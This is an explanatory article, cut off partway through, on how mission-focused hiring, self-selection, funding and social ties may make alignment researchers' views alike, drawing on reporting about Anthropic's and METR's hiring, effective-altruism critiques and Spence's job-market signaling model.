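# How deterrent recruiting and self-selection shape the views of alignment researchers

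## What deterrent recruiting is and how AI safety organizations hire

Deterrent recruiting is hiring that deliberately makes a job less attractive to people who lack commitment to its mission. An employer may pay less than applicants could earn elsewhere, warn them that the work is hard, or ask what they would give up for the cause. The employer hopes that people drawn by salary or prestige will withdraw. The phrase is not an established technical term. Economists would treat most of this behaviour as *screening*, which means using a test, burden or choice to learn something about applicants that the employer cannot observe directly. The applicants' side is *self-selection*, their own choices to apply, accept, stay or leave.

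Some AI safety organizations hire in roughly this way, and such organizations employ many of the people who study how dangerous AI is. If they hire only people who already share their view of the danger, agreement among their researchers is weaker evidence about the danger than it looks. People disagree about how much of the agreement comes from hiring and how much from funding, social ties or experience on the job.

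Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable. Some study the inner workings of neural networks, others test models for deception, and a few do mathematics on idealized agents. They work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Recruiters in the field also use "value-alignment" in a different sense, to mean agreement between a candidate and an organization on aims, and often on a wider set of beliefs.

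Much of the field developed in close contact with effective altruism, a social and philosophical movement that took shape around Oxford in about 2010. Its adherents try to work out, using evidence and argument, how their money or working time can do the most good, and then to act on the answer. Members of Giving What We Can, one of its first organizations, pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity; another, 80,000 Hours, advises people on careers. Many effective altruists came to rank extinction from AI among the most important problems, and donors from the movement paid for a good part of early alignment research. Plenty of alignment researchers do not belong to the movement, but it gave the field's first employers a pool of applicants who had read the same things, often knew one another, and were used to the idea of personal sacrifice.

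### The forms, and what each costs the recruit

| Form | What the recruit bears | Whom it tends to put off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay below the alternatives | Lost income for as long as the job lasts | People with good outside offers and no strong wish for this work |
| Long or unpaid trials | Weeks of time and perhaps lost wages, even if no offer follows | People with jobs, children or visa limits, whatever they believe |
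| Explicit warnings | Nothing at the time; the hardship later, if it is real | People who believe the warning and mind the hardship |
| Values interviews | An hour or so | People who do not share the values and will not pretend to |
| Questions about sacrifice | Nothing, unless the answer binds | People who would refuse the sacrifice and admit it |

A low salary is a real cost because everyone who takes the job bears it. Saying that one would accept a low salary is *cheap talk*, a statement that costs the speaker nothing. People who do not mean it can say it just as easily, so it is a poor way to screen applicants. Pledges fall between the two. Signing one is free, but a pledge that binds the signer to hand over money later can cost more than years of reduced pay.

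A deterrent's strength also depends on the applicant. A salary that halves an engineer's income may double a philosopher's, so the same offer can deter one and attract the other. Not every low salary is deterrent recruiting in the sense used here. A small nonprofit may pay little because it has little money, not to test applicants, although they then sort themselves much as they would under a deliberate policy.

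Warnings are harder to classify. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described four types of people the company avoids hiring even when they are highly skilled, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people he refuses to hire* (2026). In the headline of the Turkish paper Gazete Oksijen's version, *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), he tells people with the wrong aim not to apply. The article also reports that he prefers staff who have low egos, work well in teams and care about the public good. A warning like this requires nothing of the listener, so it can change who applies only if people recognize themselves in the description and conclude that they would fail the interview or dislike the job.

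### Anthropic's culture interview

The fullest public accounts of mission-heavy hiring in AI concern Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was founded by former OpenAI staff. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), she said Anthropic uses the interview to show candidates what the company is like and to learn how they would work with colleagues. She also cautioned against hiring people because they resemble the interviewer, and advised employers to write down the qualities they want and assess them as objectively as they can. As she describes it, the interview is a fairly ordinary test of fit, with little to deter candidates.

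Axios reported in August 2026, in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, that every Anthropic candidate goes through a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Another candidate wrote on Blind, a site where employees post anonymously about their workplaces, that they had honestly answered that a fall to zero would not make them happy, and that they wanted to do good while building a business that could sustain itself. The candidate thought the interviewer didn't like the answer. Axios does not report whether the candidate received an offer.

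Most of the details come from anonymous sources. The stock question was reported by that one applicant, who feared for future job opportunities, and in posts on Blind that outsiders cannot check. A former employee familiar with the process said that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which may explain why some candidates remember a question about a stock crash and others a more general one about safety decisions that would reduce revenue. Two former employees told Axios that the question about money was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025. The interview therefore seems to be as old as the company, but that question seems to have been added later.

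The addition may be connected with the price of the shares. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, put the company's value in July 2025 at $61.5 billion; after its stock market flotation in November 2026 it was $1.35 trillion. Axios reported, from a single unnamed source, that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. His public remarks are consistent with this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, reported that he told a podcast he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture and wants everyone to have faith that everyone else is "working for the right reason". Anthropic had about 2,500 employees at the time and 5,300 by the flotation, so if both counts are right, more than half the staff had arrived within nine months.

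Anthropic publishes a milder account. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company lists seven values, the last of which is "Put the mission first", and tells applicants for technical roles to expect questions about their experience and what motivates them. For other roles it wants, among other things, "a genuine interest in the mission". Another version of the page, *Join the team*, has the same seven values and similar wording about motivation. Neither version contains anything about falling stock or negotiating an offer.

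The company is open about wanting to know applicants' motives. In May 2025 it barred them from using AI on key application questions, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it was looking for "signals on what candidates value". Burleigh reported that the company changed the policy two months later to let applicants refine their materials with AI.

Judging by public figures, recruits to Anthropic give up very little money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that staff software engineers could expect base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000. A later article by Fore, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (2026), reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the flotation, and that an estimated 598 employees other than the founders each held over $100 million.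 That average is a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect, because early staff received their shares when the company was worth far less. But even a newcomer who professes a willingness to make sacrifices gets one of the better-paid jobs in the industry.

Two features do make Anthropic's offers less attractive to some applicants. Axios cited a source familiar with the process as saying that Anthropic does not negotiate its offers. Someone who would have bargained for more loses the difference, though an employer might adopt such a rule simply to pay comparable employees the same, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic meant it as a test of commitment. An applicant who takes the stock question seriously learns that the company might one day deliberately destroy the value of their shares, and ought to value the offer a little lower. To that extent the question is a warning, and it matters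 most to people who care mainly about the money.

An earlier practice came closer to imposing a real financial cost. Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, when it had about forty people. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), he recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and adding that all the co-founders had done so. He found it "a bit ambiguous" whether the offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. Pledges of that size, if kept, would now be worth enormous sums. Vendrov is writing from memory about a junior job, however, and one recruiter's question does not establish a policy. Anthropic's current careers page instead offers to match employees' donations one for one, up to a quarter of their equity grant. This sorts people in the opposite way, by making the job more attractive to the committed without making it worse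 for anyone else, since matching is worth nothing to someone who does not plan to give.

Whatever the early filter was, the people who passed it did not all have the same motive. Vendrov describes a lunch where someone said they were all there because they worried about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster). A teammate replied that some of them were there because the technology was cool and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the subject changed.

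Businesses have since begun selling preparation for the company's interviews. Fore reported that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Aline Lerner, who founded the coaching firm Interviewing.io, has defended the expense as sensible when the job raises a candidate's salary by $200,000. Her firm's guide, *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, draws on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026. It warns software engineers that recruiters test for agreement with the mission in the opening half-hour call, which candidates can fail, and that interviewers test for it again in the values round. Another site, IGotAnOffer, sorts the culture interview's questions into five types, with examples. The spending shows that applicants prize the job, and anyone who wants to rehearse the values round can find the material. But much of the money presumably goes on preparing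 for the coding rounds, so the spending does not show that people are buying insincere answers.

The company also hires for more than commitment to its mission. Boris Cherny, who designed its programming tool Claude Code, said at a conference covered by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic likes generalists and people with low egos. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that its hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Most of its recruits will never do alignment research. Fore counted more than 500 open roles in August 2026, of which about 90 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Amodei's reported worry about motives concerned newer employees in general, so it is weak evidence about researchers' motives.

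Besides using these tests, Anthropic does a lot to attract candidates. An advertisement for a recruiter at the company lists showing its "mission, culture, and values" to the research community as one of the duties. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the new hire to tell the rivals they turned down. Fore reports that Amodei says he does this to push those rivals to copy the practice. This kind of publicity may fill the applicant pool with like-minded people before interviews begin.

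### A nonprofit and a fellowship for comparison

METR, formerly called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" rather than presenting low pay as a test of devotion. An older, undated advertisement, ARC Evals' *Engineering Lead*, offered about $250,000 to $400,000. METR's *Technical Recruiter* lists negotiating compensation among the job's duties, whereas Anthropic reportedly refuses to negotiate pay.

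METR, however, is a nonprofit and has no shares to give. Someone who could work at either METR or Anthropic gives up equity by choosing METR, and since Anthropic went public, that equity may be worth a great deal of money. People who join METR therefore come closer to making the sacrifice that Anthropic's interviewers reportedly ask candidates to imagine, though METR does not seem to emphasize it.

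METR screens for mission early, in its recruiter's first interviews, which cover "technical skills, culture fit, and mission alignment". Later stages focus more on skill. They include a code screen, take-home work tests and technical interviews, and may also include a behavioural interview and an in-person trial. In one listing, METR calls itself mission-driven but describes the job in terms of research execution and software engineering.

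The trial is the demanding part for applicants. METR has described a trial of a few weeks as its usual last stage of hiring. In a job listing, METR (2023) gave a range of one to four weeks and offered hourly pay for any work test expected to take more than an hour. Spending a few weeks away from an existing job is a burden, but how much of one depends on people's circumstances, not their beliefs. The trial also lets METR watch someone work, which is harder to rehearse for than a question about motives.

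At the application stage, METR does the opposite of deterrent recruiting. METR (2026) encouraged people to apply even if their background seemed an imperfect fit, because it would rather read more applications than miss a promising candidate. In another 2026 posting, METR added that it can probably sponsor a visa.

Other organizations in the field may well hire differently. Some people who hire for them describe values questions that in practice measure how well an applicant knows the community, through the events they have attended, the programmes they have joined and the vocabulary they use. Such questions deter outsiders without asking anyone to sacrifice anything, and the deterrence may be unintentional. Fellowships give newcomers a fixed period of research, and paid ones reduce what they must give up to enter the field. The Undercover Recruiter's *How to Get a Job at Anthropic in 2027*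 (2026) recommends the paid Anthropic Fellows Program as one of the most realistic routes for people early in their careers or changing fields.

### Alike in what, and among whom

Homogeneity can be measured as low spread in a specified trait within a specified group. Alignment researchers can be alike in at least four traits: their *aims*, such as putting safety before profit; their *risk estimate*, a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control; their *methods*, such as experiments on current models or mathematical proof; and their *research agenda*, a line of technical or policy work with its own account of the problem and of how to make progress on it. Researchers can easily share one of these traits and differ in another. For example, two people who both put the risk at 40% may spend their careers on different agendas, one on reading the internal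 states of neural networks and the other on a treaty to halt AI development.

The reported question about the stock concerns a candidate's aims. A candidate who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 60% could both sincerely say they would accept the loss, and an interviewer could not tell from the answer which research either would choose to do. If such hiring narrows the range of risk estimates or research agendas, it must do so indirectly, through other beliefs that people who share the aim tend to have in common.

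The choice of group matters just as much. Take four researchers whose risk estimates are 10%, 10%, 50% and 50%, and two organizations that employ two each. If one hires both of the 10% people and the other hires both of the 50% people, each office is in perfect agreement. Swap one person from each and both offices hold the widest disagreement possible, yet the field consists of the same four people with the same four opinions. For organizations of equal size the general rule is:

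total variance = average variance within organizations + variance between the organizations' averages

The total variation is 400 squared percentage points in both cases. With like-minded pairs, all of it is between the organizations, and the swap moves it all within them.

If hiring only determines where people work, it can therefore make views uniform within each organization while leaving the field as varied as before. The field narrows when people never apply, or when those whom one employer rejects or puts off find no other place in it. The latter is more likely if most employers apply the same test. Similar views at one employer don't show whether the field has narrowed. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), wrote that Dario Amodei's output "has established a constellation of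 beliefs" at Anthropic. This describes similarity within one company and attributes it to the chief executive's essays, memos and talks, which reach employees after they are hired.

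## Three views of what mission-heavy hiring does

Critics of mission-heavy hiring believe it makes researchers think alike and so less likely to notice their mistakes (the narrowing view). Defenders believe it keeps an organization working on the problem its founders set out to solve (the protective view). Others doubt that hiring does much of either, and attribute researchers' shared opinions to the community they come from, the donors who pay them and their colleagues (the weak-filter view).

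The narrowing and protective views are compatible, because a filter could keep an organization on course while leaving it with nobody who can see that the course is wrong. The weak-filter view conflicts with both, since an interview that most applicants can talk their way through won't do much to narrow opinion or protect a mission.

### The filter narrows thought

Carla Zoe Cremer set out the narrowing argument in 2020, drawing on about five years' experience of effective altruism. She wrote about the movement as a whole and discussed AI safety mainly as the cause she considered most prestigious.

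She first grants that hiring for agreement is efficient, since people who already agree about methods, norms and priorities spend little time arguing about them. She notes that nobody could get much done if colleagues kept debating whether the scientific method works.

But the movement is trying to answer unsettled questions, such as what is valuable and how to secure it over very long periods. It will make mistakes, and its success depends on someone noticing them. Cremer worries most about assumptions that a group has never examined, either because its members have not looked into the alternatives they know of or because they do not realize they are assuming anything. Exposing such an assumption requires a member who disagrees strongly enough to demand an investigation and colleagues who take the demand seriously. A group that hires for agreement has few members who would make that demand.

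Cremer thinks that several habits of the movement make this worse over time. Its leaders started out similar to one another, they move between the organizations that give money and those that receive it, and they tend to fund and hire people who think as they do. Members prize intelligence and defer to people they consider exceptionally clever. When a junior person questions a leader's decision, onlookers cannot easily tell whether that person disagrees or has failed to understand, so anyone who raises a deep objection risks a reputation for being slow. Small objections are less risky, so a group can have plenty of them and conclude that its culture of criticism is healthy. Meanwhile, the type of person who fits in becomes easy to recognize, and people of that type apply for jobs while others leave or never join.

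Cremer's strongest numbers are about ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. She allows that effective altruists may be right, but also lists selection, shared reading and groupthink as possible causes. The comparison does not show which of these explains the gap, and a movement devoted to doing the most good would probably attract consequentialists anyway. Much of her other evidence is what she saw herself, and she admits that she does not know how common it is. She also accepts that too much variety can make a group dysfunctional, and asks for research on the right balance.

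Cremer complained that people in the movement used the term "value-alignment" constantly without defining it. In *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, a group of effective altruists writing collectively as ConcernedEAs defined it. On their account, people who call someone value-aligned usually mean that the person accepts a package of views which the movement's main institutions share and promote, as well as wanting to do the most good possible. The package, little of which follows from wanting to do good, includes utilitarianism, longtermism (the belief that influencing the far future is a key moral priority), a habit of treating beliefs as probabilities to revise, a broadly optimistic reading of history, and a preference for technocratic philanthropy. It also includes an approach to existential risk in which analysts list individual dangers, estimate the probability of each, and look mostly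 for technical remedies.

If the ConcernedEAs are right, interviewers who mean to test for shared aims are partly testing for shared methods. A political scientist might badly want to prevent an AI catastrophe but distrust numerical estimates of its probability and think the remedy lies in antitrust law. She would share the aim but not much of the package of views that usually comes with it. An interviewer who rejects her as "not aligned" turns away the kind of disagreement that Cremer thinks a group needs. The ConcernedEAs, who took some of their proposals from Cremer, want organizations to seek out people with heterodox views, partly so that devil's advocates can believe what they argue. For mid-level and senior research jobs, they would prefer a subject expert to a candidate with better credentials in the movement. However, they argue from their knowledge of the movement and offer no hiring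 records. A direct test of the claim would compare how candidates like the political scientist fare against candidates who hold the whole package.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues looked at AI safety itself. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) they describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and its own ways of producing knowledge. A summary of the research from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, stresses how widely its members have spread through the tech industry, universities and policy organizations. The study follows the community's ideas through four channels:

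- Career advisers and web forums, which help newcomers decide what to read and what to work on.
- Forecasting, in which people put dates and probabilities on the arrival of powerful AI.
- Safety research, much of which its writers post online without peer review and others quickly build on.
- Prize competitions, which offer money for work on questions the community cares about.

Interviewed on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many of the recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. They had often read the same few books, among them Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on machines that outthink people, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, on existential risk. Money also helped spread the ideas. The researchers began with the FTX Future Fund's grants. The fund was the charity of the cryptocurrency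 billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and it collapsed with his exchange. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that they thought of the money as just another grant, without asking what ideas lay behind it.

Later papers have adopted this description. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, calls the community dynamic but insular, with its own terminology and overlapping funding networks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed's study as a warning about "epistemic monoculture" and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes requiring researchers to document their work and share it publicly so that outsiders could check and challenge it, even if the community stayed as close-knit as it is. It doesn't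 propose changes to hiring, so one can accept the description without concluding that anyone should recruit differently.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about hiring. First, it selects its subjects partly by what they believe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, quotes the study as saying that practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Members of a community defined by that interest will share it, so the study can show how ideas spread but not how uniform alignment researchers' views are. Second, Ahmed herself keeps meeting people who wear effective altruist merchandise and tell her that they like the community but do not agree with all its ideas.

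The other weakness is that most of the transmission she and her colleagues describe happens outside hiring. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career in AI safety and only then joins a tech company. By the time an interviewer asks about the mission, this student has held the expected views for years. The study is therefore better evidence that a community makes people alike than that a job interview does.

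### The filter protects the mission

In a talk published by Bain Capital Ventures, Daniela Amodei advised startups to hire for written values, not for likeness to the interviewer. Her advice is in effect a reply to Cremer, although she wasn't answering critics. Interviewers will always favour somebody, so without a values test they would choose by their own taste. A written standard could well admit a wider range of people.

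She adds that the standard has to be concrete. A company may ask people to be "kind but direct", but what one person considers kind may seem blunt to another. She considers a value useful if someone can leave a meeting knowing what they will do differently because of it. The firm's introduction to the talk presents Anthropic as wanting its staff on the same page "while allowing for disagreement and evolution along the way".

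One commenter replying to the ConcernedEAs advises organizations to have specific values and accept that these limit their appeal. The commenter compares the published values of several large companies. Cargill has "Do the Right Thing", Lockheed Martin has "Do What's Right", and Shell has honesty, integrity and respect. No applicant would object to any of these, so they cannot screen anyone out. Google's longer list includes "Democracy on the web works", which a reasonable person might dispute. But a list that screens people out has to include something that decent applicants disagree about, so the people who write it decide which disagreements to keep out of the organization. A written test can be fairer than an unwritten one, as Amodei's argument shows, but whether it narrows opinion less depends on what the employer writes.

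*Field-Building and Deep Models*, an essay written as a dialogue, gives a different reason for hiring people who agree. Its two characters, composites of several people's views, both want to reduce the risk from AI. Albert worries that the community hires too many people who resemble its existing members. Ben replies that a team has to share "deep models" of its problem, meaning a detailed picture of how the problem works and what would count as progress.

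Ben argues by analogy with startups. Founders who have worked on something new for a while reach conclusions ten or more steps of reasoning away from what most people believe, and then make thousands of decisions that depend on them. A co-founder who does not share at least 90% of the founders' models is therefore a liability. Ben applies this to many other roles too. An operations manager planning a workshop has to weigh food against travel and comfortable furniture, and can do that well only by understanding what the workshop is for. Ben exempts restaurants and corner shops, because people already know how to run them.

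Ben is less sure how this carries over to research. He points out that the community's way of thinking led it to notice the danger from AI early and produced results such as logical induction, a theory of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. He would be reluctant to separate those results from the culture. Albert offers Stuart Russell as a counterexample. He thinks Russell, a prominent computer scientist, could make many of the same inferences himself. If leading researchers can reach the same conclusions independently, the field can give them money and time to think without insisting on a shared outlook.

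Much depends on whether the shared models are right. Ben borrows the investor Peter Thiel's remark that startups resemble cults, except that they are right about something important. A startup learns fairly soon whether it is right from whether customers pay. A team trying to prevent a catastrophe gets no evidence that clear unless the catastrophe happens, so its members can keep sharing a mistaken model for much longer.

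In the comments on the dialogue, one reader proposed that opinions should vary little within each organization (the first term in the variance rule) and a lot between organizations (the second term), so that each team explores its own idea in depth while the field as a whole explores many. Someone replied that all organizations must still have some things in common. A startup might have to get twenty steps right to succeed, ten that apply to any startup and ten specific to its product. An investor who backs many startups wants them all to share the first ten and differ on the rest. People in alignment have not agreed which assumptions belong in the common ten. The commenters' suggestions ranged from having read *Superintelligence* to having a record of giving to charity. If every employer applies the same strict requirements, organizations will also stop differing from one another, and the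 field will end up where Cremer feared.

Ben complicates his position by conceding that the researchers he had talked to at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment nonprofit, said they most wanted people who understood their models and still disagreed. Testing for understanding is different from testing for agreement, but an interviewer may confuse the two because someone who rejects a long chain of reasoning can look very much like someone who has not followed it.

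Effective altruists who favour moderate salaries offer another defence of the filter. They argue that high pay attracts people who care less about doing good, and that these people gradually change an organization through ordinary decisions. A researcher who doesn't share the organization's aim, for example, may choose the most interesting question over the one whose answer would help most. Managers tend to hire people like themselves, so each less committed recruit makes another more likely. One advocate recalled two colleagues with different aims who disrupted the work of ten people and nearly drove out some of the best.

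The argument is weak in its use of pay, because the same salary can deter one applicant and attract another for reasons unrelated to commitment. It also has an implication its advocates don't want. If managers hire people like themselves, committed managers hire more people who share their opinions, which is how Cremer thinks a group loses its critics.

casebash, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a sharper example. Three people from one organization that did forecasting and evaluations had just announced a startup, and casebash feared that work of this kind would speed up AI development. The comment grants a large part of the narrowing view: such organizations benefit from employing people who are less worried about AI, because a range of viewpoints counters bias. But colleagues can share information freely with those people only if they can trust them not to use it to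 cash in on the AI boom. casebash concludes that organizations should be more careful about whom they hire. The episode shows how one bad experience can make employers retreat to hiring the like-minded even when they value variety. It is weaker evidence that mission tests prevent such departures. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competing company because they cared about safety, and a test for commitment to safety would have passed every one of them.

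Some people defend demanding entry routes without pointing to any particular harm. The forum post *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships, the usual way into AI safety, suit beginners but put off established professionals, who have to quit a job, take a large pay cut and join a three-month programme with no promise of work afterwards. The post proposes inviting people with strong records to a short workshop and then offering them grants to change careers. A commenter replied that the obstacles may do some good by selecting people who are really committed, and called such filters "underrated", but acknowledged that family commitments would stop some people however much they cared. By the commenter's account, the filter therefore selects for both commitment and personal circumstances, and nobody in the exchange knew how much each contributes.

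The most ambitious defence is that people who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. In a reply to the ConcernedEAs, one commenter conceded that people often use "value-aligned" to mean holding the orthodox views, but called this a misuse. The commenter argued that the term properly requires only that a person places some value on benefits to others and thinks that helping more is better than helping less. Even a socialist who sabotages shipments of foreign aid would qualify, if he believed this was the best way to help and would do something else if he changed his mind about the facts. Employers who tested only for these two conditions could protect the mission and still hire people with almost any opinion about AI.

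Vendrov describes something close to this at Anthropic in 2022. After his interviews had gone well, he told one of the co-founders that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late, and that any strategy had to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder said he was wrong and that serious people in Washington were watching closely. Vendrov looks back on that as the moment he decided to join, and the disagreement evidently did not stop Anthropic from hiring him.

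Many people who want to avert an AI catastrophe, however, think that companies should not be building frontier models at all. They share Anthropic's goal but reject its means, and most of them presumably never apply. An interviewer can be open to argument about means and still hear little of it, because accepting the job already involves accepting the company's main strategy, which leaves more room for argument about smaller questions than about large ones.

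### The filter explains little

The weak-filter view is pieced together from arguments that several people have given, usually while making some other point. No one cited here claims that hiring explains little overall.

The part about Anthropic's interview is an inference from reporting on the company's pay, growth and applicants. When a job can make people rich, those who do not care about the mission have a strong reason to claim that they do, and some can pay for coaching. Rapid growth also weakens the interview as a filter. According to Axios, an employee nominated for the task conducts each culture interview, and in a company that has doubled within a year, some of those employees may be new themselves. Dario Amodei's reported doubts about newer staff suggest that he does not fully trust the filter either.

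This inference has limits. Coaching can help uncommitted applicants pass, but it doesn't bring back people who never applied because talk of the mission put them off. The inference also doesn't generalize from a rich company with thousands of staff to a nonprofit with twenty, which has no shares to attract insincere applicants and where one person may interview everybody.

The argument about social ties and funders has clearer advocates. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members work in a handful of buildings in a few cities and are often one another's friends, partners and former colleagues. It warns that people in such a setting can mistake groupthink for truth. Donors with ties to effective altruism dominate the funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working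 on the transition to advanced AI, and a small circle of like-minded donors also pays for programmes that train new researchers. The criticism extends to Coefficient, which Transformer names as its own main funder.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has applied this kind of explanation to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside neural networks. He called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, described why academics join in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Professors can take up a topic for these reasons without anyone screening them for their values. Hendrycks's remark is a critic's opinion of other people's motives,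 though, and enthusiasm for a method may also spread because the method looks promising.

Experience on the job can have a similar effect. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected trouble getting a result cleared for publication wondered why they should spend time on it. That would push colleagues towards the same safe topics whatever they believed on arrival. The pressure at Anthropic is friendlier. Amodei addresses the whole staff twice a month in talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to The Washington Post as quoted by Slashdot. The time he gives to the company's culture, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, may be a sign that he does not expect hiring alone to produce a shared outlook, but it may equally be that the talks work because interviewers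 have already picked people disposed to listen.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and is now among their harshest critics, offers some evidence that not all employees adopt a company's founding ideology, even a strong one. In the conversation with Hendrix, Torres argued that a bundle of utopian ideas inspired all the leading AI companies, but added that many of their employees do not accept those ideas or do not know about them. Torres has contacts at Google DeepMind who work on specific technical problems and reject the outlook that inspired the company's founders. This evidence is somewhat more credible because it runs against Torres's broader argument, although a critic's contacts are not a random sample of the staff.

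The weak-filter view runs into difficulty because its alternative causes often work through hiring. A donor who favours one agenda pays for organizations that recruit people to pursue it. Friendship matters partly because friends hire each other. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was "so much easier" than checking a stranger. This is selection by an employer and may well narrow a team's opinions, but it is not deterrent recruiting, because no one was trying to discourage anyone and a stranger's dedication would not have helped. So the evidence for social ties counts against the importance of sacrifice questions and values interviews, but it leaves open whether hiring in a broader sense makes researchers alike.

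### The questions on which the views part

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much speed is worth giving up for more criticism, but mostly about five questions of fact.

1. *What does the filter select for?* The narrowing view requires interviewers to reward the ConcernedEAs' package of beliefs, or easy familiarity with it. The protective view requires them to recognize sincere commitment to the aim. If what they mostly pick up is preparation, or freedom from family obligations, both views lose much of their force.

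2. *How far do its effects spread?* Critics who worry about the whole field need to show that the people whom one employer turns away or puts off do not simply do the same research elsewhere. Defenders need much less, since a filter can protect one organization's mission without affecting anyone outside it.

3. *Do researchers in fact think alike, and about what?* Surveys that found wide disagreement about the risk from AI would be awkward for the narrowing view, but they would not refute it. Cremer's claim is that groups tolerate small disagreements and exclude central ones. Two researchers who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and 80% may both take for granted that such a number means something, and that technical research is the way to lower it.

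4. *When do their views form?* Someone might acquire an opinion as a student, bring it to the interview, pick it up from colleagues a year later, or keep it only because those who disagreed have resigned. A single survey of current staff cannot tell these apart. It would take repeated questions to the same people, from before they applied until after some of them had left. The weak-filter view predicts that opinions converge mostly before the interview or after the first day at work.

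5. *Does likeness harm the work?* Philosophers and economists have built models of when a varied group of scientists outperforms a uniform one, and the answer depends on the problem. Here Cremer and Ben are partly talking about different stretches of time. She concedes that agreement makes a team faster at reaching its next goal, and worries about a movement that hopes to steer the far future and may have picked the wrong goals. He has in mind a small team that must make thousands of decisions soon, and cannot stop to argue about each one.

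## Whether a costly entry test selects for belief

Since the 1970s, economists who study screening have argued that employers can use a burden to identify people with a trait they want but cannot observe, as long as those people find the burden easier to bear than others do. It is less clear that a burden would identify people who share a belief about AI, because belief is only one of many reasons people accept a burden.

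### How a cost separates applicants

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the standard account. An employer cannot tell how productive an applicant will be, but it can see characteristics such as education. Spence calls a visible characteristic a *signal* if people can acquire it at some cost in money, time or psychological strain, unlike age, which they cannot change.

In his example, one group produces work worth 1 to the employer and another produces work worth 2. Education does not affect their productivity, but the less productive find it harder, so a quantity y of education costs them y and costs the more productive y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount, y*, is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly.

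Nobody has a reason to get any amount of education other than zero or y*. A less productive person earns 1 without education and keeps 2 − y* with it, so she goes without if y* is above 1. A more productive person also earns 1 without education but keeps 2 − y*/2 with it, so she gets it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. The employer finds that its educated recruits really are more productive, so it keeps the requirement.

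Education works as a signal only if it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost both the same, any requirement worth meeting for one group would be worth meeting for the other, and the employer would learn nothing. Spence adds that a signal may work for one kind of job and not another, because its cost may vary with one ability but not with a different one. For instance, giving up salary could show that a researcher is devoted without showing that she has good judgment.

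A test can also sort people accurately and leave all of them worse off. If the two groups are the same size and there is no test, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With an education requirement of 1.5, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but spend 0.75 on meeting the requirement, which leaves them with 1.25. A requirement of 1.9 would sort no better and would cost the more productive group more.

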